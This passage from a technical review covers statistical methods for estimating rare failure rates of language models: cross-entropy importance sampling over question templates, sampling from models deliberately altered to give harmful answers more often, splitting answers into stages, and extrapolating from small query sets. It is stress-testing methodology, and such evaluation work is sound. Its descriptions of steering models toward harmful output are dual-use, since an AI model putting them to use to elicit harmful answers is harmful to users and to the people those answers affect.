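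Hesterberg's remedy for a bad proposal is to mix in some of the original distribution:

$$\tilde Q(z) = (1-\lambda)\,Q(z) + \lambda\,P(z).$$

No weight can then exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the largest possible weight is 10, and even a useless proposal needs only about ten times as many trials as uniform sampling. Hesterberg generally used λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

The mixture also helps when the tester wants to measure several things in one run. In one of Hesterberg's examples, a proposal designed for a small probability cut the variance of that estimate by a factor of 37 but raised the variance of another, an ordinary average, by a factor of 1,433. For a language model, inputs chosen because they cause arithmetic mistakes may be a poor sample for measuring harmful answers.

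### The cross-entropy method

A tester usually doesn't know where the failures are before the test begins. Kim and colleagues find them during the test with the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s for simulating rare events. Their proposal has a separate probability distribution for each blank in a template. The method works as follows:

1. Give every value of every blank the same probability.
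2. Draw N questions, filling each blank independently, and run a trial on each.
3. Keep the failures. If there are none, leave the proposal as it is and start the next round.
4. Weight each failure by P/Q, and work out what share of the total weight belongs to each value of each blank.
5. Move each value's probability a tenth of the way towards its share.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been ten rounds.
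7. Mix the result with the uniform distribution, with λ set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.
8. Estimate the failure rate from M weighted trials, and compute a 99% confidence interval from the variance of the weighted scores.

The weights in step 4 correct for the uneven sampling that earlier rounds introduced. Once the proposal favours a value, more failures will have that value simply because more of the sampled questions do. Without the weights, each round would exaggerate the pattern found in the previous one.

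*The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) derives the shares in step 4 by making the proposal as close as possible to an ideal one. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Minimising this divergence gives a simple formula, whereas finding the proposal with the lowest variance is generally a hard optimisation problem.

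Step 5, called smoothing, keeps a value's probability from dropping to zero just because no failure in one round had that value. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) explain in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* that a probability that reaches zero usually stays there. They got the best results by moving 40 to 90% of the way in each round, compared with the 10% that Kim and colleagues chose.

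#### Overshooting the best split

The slow pace is useful because the method's target puts too many trials in the cluster. In the example with the 5% cluster, the target is 82% of the trials, because 82% of the failures are there. At θ = 82%, the two terms of V are 0.05 and 0.95, which add up to 1, so there is no gain over uniform sampling. The remaining 18% of the trials have to cover 95% of the inputs, and the extra uncertainty there cancels out the reduction in uncertainty from the cluster.

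This is because Kim and colleagues take the ideal proposal to be proportional to $P(z)q(z)$, without the square root. The formulas with and without the root agree when each input always fails or always passes, but differ when the same input can pass or fail by chance, or when the proposal can't separate the failing inputs from their neighbours.

After ten slow rounds with enough failures in each, the cluster's share of the trials rises from 5% to 55%, still short of the target. Mixing with λ = 0.1 lowers that share to 50%, which gives a gain of 2.4, close to the best possible 2.6. If each round moved 70% of the way to the target instead, the gain would be only 1.4.

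#### Patterns that involve two blanks

Because the method fills each blank independently, it can't always restrict its samples to the combinations that cause failures. Suppose a model fails only when it multiplies 35 by 43 or 15 by 47. The method will learn to favour 35 and 15 in one blank and 43 and 47 in the other. About half the time, it will draw 35 × 47 or 15 × 43, which the model gets right. With more such pairs, a larger share of the trials would go to harmless combinations.

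### The experiment on school mathematics

Kim and colleagues tested the method on their nine templates and three models. They used votes over 4, 8 and 16 answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and over 8, 16 and 24 for gpt-oss-20b-low. They varied N from 500 to 100,000 questions per round and M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 trials.

#### How strongly the failures cluster

They first looked at where the failures fell across each template. The table shows their three main examples. The last column is the largest possible gain from knowing that one value, calculated with the formula for a single cluster.

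| Model | Value | Share of inputs | Share of failures | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 for cups of water in the recipe's ratio | 6.7% | 86% | 2.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b-low | 2/7 of the golf or tennis balls are blue | 3.2% | 82% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35 hectares or square yards of fruit | 11% | 81% | 2.0 |

The models often repeated a mistake when they answered the same question again. Kim and colleagues show eight answers by gpt-oss-20b-low to a question about remoras on a 1,920-foot whale. In five of them, the model miscopied the length as 192 feet and concluded that the remoras were 100% as long as the whale, instead of 10%.

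To measure clustering in every template, they calculated the total variation distance for each blank. This is the share of failures that would have to move to other values to spread the failures evenly. It is zero for an even spread and close to 1 if all the failures have one value out of many. They write that most templates had a blank with a distance of about 0.9, but by their figures only six of the 17 combinations of model and template reached it. The lowest was 0.21, for Gemini on a template about popcorn.

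Small numbers of failures also inflate this measure. Qwen's failure rate on the sugar template is 0.02%, which gives about 21 failures in one pass through the questions. If these fell at random across a blank with 50 possible values, most values would have none, and the distance would be about 0.65. The three largest distances on that template were between 0.80 and 0.94, so the failures do cluster there, but less strongly than they appear to from the distances alone.

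#### What majority voting does to the clusters

Majority voting removes mistakes that a model makes occasionally, but not those it makes most of the time. Suppose a model gets one question wrong in 10% of its answers and another in 60%, always with the same wrong number. With a vote over 4 answers and ties counted as failures, it fails the first question 5.2% of the time and the second 82%. With a vote over 16, it fails the first 0.006% of the time and the second 86%. The second question's failure rate goes from 16 times the first's to about 14,000 times.

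The fruit template shows how much this can matter. With a vote over 16 answers, nearly all of Gemini's failures involve multiplying 35 by 43. Only one question in 540 requires this multiplication, or about 150 questions, and Gemini fails these about half the time. With a vote over 4 answers, Gemini fails 0.87% of the template's questions. The 35 × 43 questions make up only 0.19% of the template, so even if Gemini failed all of them, at least 79% of its failures would be on other questions.

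#### Savings

Kim and colleagues define the gain as the number of trials under uniform sampling divided by the number under their method, for a 99% interval of the same width. The table gives some of their results with λ = 0.1.

| Model and template | Lowest K | Middle K | Highest K | Failure rate at highest K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit | 1.06 | 2.75 | 156 | 0.095% |
| Qwen, fruit | 5.36 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 0.31% |
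| Qwen, remoras | 3.68 | 6.50 | 16.4 | 0.061% |
| gpt-oss, juggling | 2.89 | 2.80 | 4.45 | 0.034% |
| Gemini, popcorn | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.6% |

The 156-fold gain is an outlier. Of the 52 gains reported for λ = 0.1, the next largest is 17, 46 are below 10, and the median is about 2.8. Gemini's gain on the fruit template with K = 16 falls to about 85 with λ = 0.3 and 83 with λ = 0.5, although most other results depend little on λ.

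At the median gain, a tester measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with 10% precision would need about 3.6 million trials instead of ten million. For GPT-6.2 Astra with 10,000-token answers, that would reduce the output cost from $4 million to $1.4 million. A gain of 156 would reduce it to about $26,000, not counting the cost of finding the failures.

#### Choices that flatter the gains

The reported gains come from the combination of N and M that worked best for each interval width, which a tester running the method once wouldn't know in advance.

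Kim and colleagues also reuse the trials from the ten learning rounds in the final estimate, so they count the total number of trials as the larger of 10N and M. This can work if the tester weights each trial by the proposal it came from, but the early rounds are less informative because their proposals are close to uniform. Owen adds that combining rounds according to their estimated variances is unsafe, because a round that happens to miss failures can have both a low estimate and a low estimated variance. A tester who draws all M trials afresh runs 10N + M trials in total, at most twice as many, so the gains would fall by half at worst.

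The check of the confidence intervals is also fairly lenient. With 100 intervals and a tolerance of one percentage point, a setting whose intervals have only a 97% chance of containing the true rate would pass about 42% of the time.

Counting each K-answer vote as one inference understates the computation required, but it doesn't affect the gain for a given K because both methods need the same number of answers per trial. For Gemini on the fruit template at K = 16, reaching a 1% relative standard error takes about 10.5 million trials with uniform sampling. A 156-fold gain reduces that to about 67,000 trials, which still require over a million answers.

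#### Stored answers

The experiment simulated these savings by drawing each vote, with replacement, from the stored answers. This can exaggerate differences between questions. Suppose Qwen gives the same wrong number in 35% of its answers to each of two questions. It would lose a vote over 16 new answers about 16% of the time on either question. But the simulation has only 16 stored answers per question, and by chance four might be wrong for one question and eight for the other. The simulated failure rates would then be 3% and 60%.

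#### Rates above one in 100,000

Despite the paper's title, none of the measured failure rates are close to one in 100,000. They range from 0.017%, or 17 in 100,000, to 12.5%. Kim and colleagues left out the nine combinations of model and template in which they found no failures. Models with five nines of reliability would be in that group. Kim and colleagues expect that a larger budget might reveal patterns there too, but they haven't tested this.

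They also write that gains are strongly correlated with rarity. This holds when comparing the popcorn template with the others, but not among the rarest failures. Ten of the 52 results with λ = 0.1 have failure rates below 0.06%, and their gains are all between 1.9 and 6.9. All six gains above 10 are at higher failure rates. A plausible reason is that very rare failures give the method fewer examples to learn from.

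The experiment has no results for K = 1, where Kim and colleagues expect the method to be less effective because occasional mistakes are harder to predict. This gap is important because many products show users a single answer without a vote.

#### Inputs outside a template

Templates also make the weights easy to calculate, since every question has the same known probability. A tester usually can't calculate the probability that a user will write a particular message. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* lists the need for exact input probabilities as a drawback of searching for failures among inputs.

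A company could sort its logged conversations into groups, such as medical questions and requests for code, and sample more from the groups where it expects failures. To estimate the overall failure rate, it would then only need to weight each group's failure rate by that group's share of the log, which it can count. But how much sampling this saves still depends on how few failures occur in the other groups.

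#### Repairing what the method finds

The learned proposal also identifies the values that cause failures. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could train the model on questions with those values or add safeguards for them. In the example with the 5% cluster, fixing every failure there would cut the failure rate from 10 to 1.8 per million. The old proposal would then be worse than uniform sampling, because it would concentrate on inputs that no longer fail. Measuring the new rate to 10% relative error by uniform sampling would take about 55 million trials, though a new proposal could take fewer if the remaining failures also clustered.

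### The starting problem

The cross-entropy method can learn only from failures. If a round has none, the proposal stays uniform. At p = $10^{-5}$, a round of 1,000 draws contains no failures 99% of the time, and all ten rounds contain none 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues' largest setting, 100,000 draws per round, would still have no failures in the first round 37% of the time, and ten rounds of that size take a million trials.

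A single failure doesn't reveal much either. If the first failure is a question about Jamie, a circus and a blue fraction of 2/7, each of those values gets 100% of the weight. The method then makes all three more likely, and it takes several more failures to show that only the fraction matters. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites similar results for Neyman allocation, where noise in a small pilot run can make the estimated best split worse than an even one.

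This limits the total saving. Suppose the tester needs ten failures from nearly uniform draws before the pattern is clear. At one failure per 100,000 trials, finding them takes about a million trials. Uniform sampling needs about 10 million trials to estimate the rate with 10% precision, so the total can't fall by more than a factor of about 10, even if all the failures are in one tiny cluster. For 1% precision, uniform sampling needs about a billion trials, so the reduction could be as large as a factor of 1,000. Importance sampling is therefore much more useful when the tester wants high precision than when a rough estimate of a very low rate is enough.

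#### Learning from near misses

The usual remedy for the starting problem is to begin with an easier event. De Boer and colleagues estimated the probability, about 1.3 in 100,000, that the shortest route through a small network with random lengths is longer than 2. In the first round, they kept the longest 10% of 1,000 simulated routes, which were those above about 0.6. They then adjusted the proposal to produce longer routes and repeated the process, raising the cut-off to 2 by the fifth round. A final sample of 100,000 gave a relative standard error of 3%. Plain sampling took 100 million samples and about 2,000 times as much computing to reach the same error.

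This works because every route has a length, so the method can learn from routes that are nearly long enough. A grader that records only pass or fail doesn't show which passes were close to failing. With majority voting, the number of wrong answers among the K can serve as a rough score. A question with six wrong answers out of 16 passes the vote, but it is a better place to look for failures than one with none. Kim and colleagues' algorithm learns only from lost votes, so using the vote counts might help it start learning sooner.

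#### Starting from a guess

A tester could also start with a proposal based on failures of an earlier version of the model. If the new version fails in the same places, the first round will contain many more failures. If it doesn't, the uniform part of the mixture will still reach the other inputs, but only at λ times the rate of uniform sampling.

A bad start can also make the method find only some of the failures. Owen ran a cross-entropy method for ten rounds of 1,000 draws on a problem with two separate failure regions. It moved towards one region, missed the other, and estimated about half the true probability. Kim and colleagues' method is less vulnerable because each blank can favour several values at once and the final mixture includes uniform draws. But at a failure rate of one in 100,000, those uniform draws may be too few to find a second cluster.

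If the method never finds a failure, its estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that importance sampling over inputs often gives this result for the rarest events. A tester who used ten rounds of 1,000 draws has then run 10,000 uniform trials without a failure. By the rule of three, these trials support an upper limit of 30 in 100,000 on the failure rate, 30 times the rate the tester set out to measure.

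## Sampling from altered models, splitting into stages and extrapolating

A search over inputs has no feedback to guide it until it finds a failure, and at a failure rate of one in 100,000 it may never find one. A tester who can also see the model's token probabilities or run its weights can instead sample from an altered model that fails more often, split the path to a failure into stages that are each more likely than the failure itself, or measure failures where they are common and extrapolate to where they are rare.

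This work on language models began with very small ones. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often random text would make a model produce one particular token as its next output. The models had one, two or four layers and always picked the most likely token. The probabilities lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have returned zero. Importance sampling over inputs gave the best estimates, but Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the known answers, which a tester measuring an unknown rate couldn't do.

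Most later methods estimate the failure probability $q(z)$ of a single fixed prompt, but p is the average of $q(z)$ over all prompts. Precise estimates for 100 prompts are little help if the failures come from prompts the tester hasn't drawn.

### Altered models

Angell and colleagues sample answers from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often. They then correct for the alteration with importance sampling, weighting each failing answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method requires the model's weights, so only the developer or someone testing a downloadable model can use it.

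The number of answers needed depends on two properties of the altered model. Let h be its failure rate, and let D measure how unevenly it raises the probabilities of different failing answers. D is zero if it multiplies them all by the same factor. For a relative standard error r, the variance formula that Yang and colleagues give leads to

$$n = \frac{1-h+D}{h\,r^2}.$$

The number of answers needed does not depend directly on the original model's failure rate. If half the altered model's answers fail and D is zero, 100 answers give 10% precision, whether the original model fails once in a thousand answers or once in a billion. If D is 9 instead, the same precision requires 1,900 answers.

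Keeping D small is harder for long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the ratio is typically 1.001, the weight after 10,000 tokens is about 22,000. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to models that reason at length, but did not test it on any.

#### What the savings amount to

Angell and colleagues report matching plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a probability of about $10^{-4}$ from 500 answers. They also measured flattery and invented facts, on 20 ordinary prompts each, and found larger advantages for rarer behaviours.

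They checked their estimates against a count of failures in 10,000 plain answers per prompt. This reference is rough at a failure rate of $10^{-4}$, where the count contains one failure on average and the exact 95% interval after one failure runs from about 2.5 to 557 per million. They also left out prompts with no failures in the 10,000. Among prompts that fail most rarely, this keeps only those that happened to fail, which makes the reference rates too high. Some of their estimates, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$, are far too low to check by counting.

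Yang and colleagues tested far rarer events with their method, iterative unalignment. It adjusts the altered model in repeated rounds to make the event more common while limiting the unevenness that D measures. The method can start without examples of the failure, but it needs a signal that rises as the event becomes more likely. Most of the events they tested were simple, such as a particular word appearing somewhere in the output, because the model's token probabilities give an accurate reference rate for such events without billions of samples.

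The next table shows their results for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, when three given words had to appear in order within ten tokens. The savings apply to getting an estimate within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of runs.

| Words | Rate | Saving in answers | Saving in computing, with training included |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 12-fold | 0.017-fold |
| the, was, people | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 113-fold | 0.42-fold |
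| a, the, king | $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 388-fold | 1.4-fold |
| the, was, village | $5.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1,020-fold | 7.6-fold |
| the, was, connect | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |

Because the altered model must be trained, the method needs more computing than plain sampling for the two most common events. For events with probabilities near one in 100,000, it reduces computing by a factor of 1.4 to 7.6. The savings become very large only for much rarer events, averaging more than 800-fold for single words with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, even with training included.

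The standard of accuracy is also loose. Plain sampling meets it with about three expected failures, compared with the 100 needed for 10% precision.

#### Failures the altered model doesn't make

An altered model can miss a kind of failure, just as a proposal can rarely reach some of the failing inputs. If the altered model hardly ever produces the kind that accounts for 80% of the original model's failures, nearly every run will give an estimate of about a fifth of the true rate. Yang and colleagues warn that no check on the observed weights can rule this out, because the missing failures have the largest weights and are the least likely to appear.

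Squared relative error, the usual measure of accuracy, can hide the problem too. It is only 1 for an estimate of zero, but 81 for an estimate ten times too high. By this measure, the event that Yang and colleagues estimated worst showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling. They therefore judged methods by how many orders of magnitude separated the estimate from the true rate in 95% of runs.

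An altered model that fails more often doesn't necessarily give a better estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* gives an example from computer code. With one altered model, a single program accounted for 99.1% of the estimated failure rate. A more strongly altered model failed more often, but none of its 1,024 answers was that program, and the estimate was 283 times too low.

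### Splitting a failure into stages

A different approach keeps the original model and divides the rare event into steps. If every failure has to pass through stages 1 to k, then

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k,$$

where each factor is the probability of reaching a stage from the one before. Five stages with a probability of 0.1 each give $p = 10^{-5}$.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent trials at each stage. The squared relative standard error of each factor is $0.9/(0.1 \times 1{,}000) = 0.009$. For a product of independent estimates, the squared errors roughly add up, which gives 0.045 for all five stages and a relative standard error of 21%. This takes 5,000 trials, while uniform sampling would need $1/(10^{-5} \times 0.045)$, or about 2.2 million, for the same precision.

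This 444-fold saving is an ideal case because it assumes that the tester can start each stage with independent examples of trials that reached the previous stage. In practice, the tester copies the few trials that got furthest, and the copies share everything that happened before the split.

A pass-or-fail grade creates only one stage, so the tester also needs a score that measures how close each trial is to the rare event, as in de Boer and colleagues' example of routes through a network. The tester can then keep the highest-scoring tenth of the trials, continue from those, and repeat. Early scores have to predict later failures, because if most failures develop from trials that score low early on, the tester will discard those trials.

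#### Weighted ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues apply this idea to partly written answers to one prompt. Suppose their method starts 1,000 answers and gives each a weight of 0.001. After a few tokens, it sorts the answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure. If ten seem likely to fail and 990 don't, the method copies members of the small group until it has 500, which share the group's total weight of 0.01. It cuts the large group to 500 answers, which share the other 0.99. The model then writes the next few tokens of all 1,000, and the process repeats. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

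The original model generates every token, and the estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups. Poor groups make the estimate noisier, because failures then come from the thinned group, where each answer has nearly twice its original weight.

Liu and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, an automatic classifier rated about 1.24 in 100,000 stories as toxic. The best of the groupings they highlight, which used the model's internal activity at first and the toxicity score later, cut the number of answers needed by a factor of 2.2 compared with plain sampling. With the toxicity score alone, the method needed 2.6 times as many answers as plain sampling, since the first words of a story rarely reveal whether it will turn toxic. Random groups needed more than five times as many.

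Even if the method needs 2.2 times fewer answers than plain sampling, measuring this rate with 10% precision would take about 3.7 million answers. Liu and colleagues used 14,336 per run, and the standard deviation of their estimates across runs was 1.6 times the true rate. They also tried their own version of Angell and colleagues' method with the same number of answers, and its estimates varied more than plain sampling's would have.

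They then tested two larger models, but in the results they highlight for Llama-3.1-8B, the three categories of request had failure rates between about 0.25% and 4%, where plain sampling takes little compute. In two of these categories, the estimates varied at least as much as estimates from 1,024 plain answers would have, though five runs per category are too few to measure this variation well.

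Keeping the original model means the answers remain useful if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, the event became 6.6 times as common. They reused the old answers to estimate the new rate. The versions guided by internal activity gave estimates within about 2% of it, while the altered-model method's estimate was 58% too low because its sampling had concentrated on the old definition.

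#### A multilevel method for random inputs

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses stages to estimate how often random inputs produce a given token, the problem Wu and Hilton posed. Its nearness score is the gap between the model's internal score for the target token and the highest score for any other token. The model produces the target token when the gap reaches zero.

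The method works on the list of numbers in the model's last layer, because small changes are easier to control in numbers than in text. At each stage it discards the lists with the lowest nearness scores, copies the others and alters the copies slightly. The alterations follow a distribution fitted to the lists that real inputs produce. If the fit is poor for unusual inputs, the estimate will be wrong however many samples the tester takes. This happened with random hexadecimal strings, where some estimates were far too low.

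Across eight kinds of random text, the method had a lower typical error than the best alternative when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, except for a near tie on the two-layer model by one measure. The alternative tended to overestimate, so it did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A tester worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the alternative.

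### Extrapolating

Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method splits each list of the model's internal numbers into two parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, enough to include events with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$. The method doesn't need to find a failing input, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently. It overestimates the probabilities of the rarest tokens, which suggests that this assumption is wrong.

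#### From a small set of queries to a large one

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across queries. They forecast the highest failure probability that any query will have in a large deployment, using a much smaller test:

1. Draw queries from the distribution expected in deployment, and find the failure probability q of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $-\ln(-\ln q)$, which rises with q.
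3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

If the line is straight, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is $10^{-6}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000.

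Jones and colleagues tested this with queries about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by much more than a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

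Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities in a single run. Estimating the probability of a harmful answer of any kind would require sampling many answers per query. Angell and colleagues used their altered models to make such estimates, then used the estimates for a similar forecast. They extrapolated much less far, from about 2,300 queries to 5,400, and nearly every request had rewordings in both sets.

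The method assumes that the top ten queries in the test resemble the worst ones in deployment. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works far better than the rest. A test of 900 queries has about a 9% chance of including such a query, so the ten highest scores would usually show no sign of the trick, while a deployment with 90,000 queries would include about nine. The forecast can also fail if users send different queries from those in the test, since Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution.

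The highest probability also differs from the failure rate p. If one query in 100,000 fails 10% of the time and the others never fail, the highest probability is 10% but p is one in a million. Jones and colleagues can combine the forecast with the measured probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one failure in a deployment, which is closer to what p measures.

#### From an altered model back to the original

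Testers can also extrapolate the original model's failure rate from altered models. Logit-path extrapolation, a 2026 method, uses a series of models that runs from the original to a version that fails often. The tester measures the failure rate at several points in the series where failures are common, plots its logarithm, and extends a straight line through the plotted points to the original model.

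In tests on harmful requests to Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling to distinguish equally well between requests the model had complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it had always refused. This doesn't show that the estimated rates were accurate. The groups also depend partly on luck, because a request with a true compliance rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being refused in all 100,000 attempts.

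ALE reduces the number of answers that need grading. It requires the token probabilities of two versions of a model, usually from before and after training meant to make a failure rarer. The tester first uses a scan that needs no grading to pick one altered model from the series, then grades 1,024 of its answers. This batch provides one point on the line. It also provides an estimate of the line's slope, because the tester can use the token probabilities to calculate how quickly each failing answer becomes likelier as the alteration gets stronger, then average over the failing answers.

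Small errors in the slope matter because the line is extrapolated over a long distance. In the paper's main example, 124 of the 1,024 answers, or 12%, failed at a strength of 4.5, where a strength of zero is the model before the training. If the slope were 2, the estimate at zero would be $0.12 \times e^{-9}$, or about 1.5 in 100,000. A slope 10% lower would raise the estimate to 3.7 in 100,000.

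The researchers compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Plain sampling comes that close 95% of the time when the sample is large enough to contain three failures on average. At a failure rate of 3 in 100,000, near the lowest they checked, that would take about 100,000 graded answers. On short pieces of code, ALE used an average of about 3,600 answers per case and graded 1,024 of them, so plain sampling would need about 28 times as many answers and 98 times as much grading. With the same number of graded answers, ALE had a typical error of 1.35-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for logit-path extrapolation.

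The straight line is an observed pattern that isn't guaranteed to hold, and it bends where nearly every answer fails. When the researchers moved the measurement one unit closer to that region, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three.

A straight line can also be fitted to a different kind of failure from the one the model actually produces. One programming task tested whether the model would read a file in a way that could run an attacker's code. After training, direct sampling of two versions found 13 failures in 150,000 answers. All 13 programs read the file safely but mishandled an error, which the benchmark's test also marked as a failure. The altered models rarely or never wrote programs like these. ALE's estimate was 14% too low for one version and too low by a factor of about eight for the other, so the closer estimate was probably luck.

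### How the methods compare

Studies of complete answers check these methods against direct counts only down to probabilities of about one in 100,000. Studies of single tokens go lower because each trial takes so little compute. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reused their results. Even so, an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ occurs only about four times in such a run, so the reference rate has a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

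The answers in these tests were also short. Yang and colleagues limited them to 50 tokens. The ALE experiments limited them to 48 tokens for short expressions and 160 for the file-reading task, with the model's reasoning switched off for both. None of the studies tested a model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer, the case in which uniform sampling costs millions of dollars.

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Measured saving over plain sampling | Lowest rate checked |
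|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | One-token output over random inputs | Weights | No factor given | $10^{-9}$, by direct counts |
| Angell and colleagues, altered model | Failures on one prompt | Weights | 10 to 20 times fewer answers | $10^{-4}$, by direct counts |
| Yang and colleagues, altered model | Failures on one prompt | Weights | 1.4 to 7.6 times less computing near $10^{-5}$ for three ordered words | $10^{-9}$, mostly from token probabilities |
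| Liu and colleagues, stages | Failures on one prompt | Internal activity | About 2 times fewer answers with good groups, none with poor ones | $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$, by direct counts |
| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, stages | One-token output over random inputs | Weights and internal activity | No factor given | $10^{-9}$, by direct counts |
| Jones and colleagues, extrapolation | Highest failure probability among many queries | Token probabilities, or many answers per query | 900 queries to forecast 90,000 | Worst of 90,000 queries, mostly from token probabilities |
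| Logit-path extrapolation | Failures on one prompt | Token probabilities of two versions | Up to 30 times fewer answers for sorting prompts | $10^{-5}$, by direct counts |
| ALE, extrapolation | Failures on one prompt | Token probabilities of two versions | About 28 times fewer answers at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | A few in 100,000, by direct counts |
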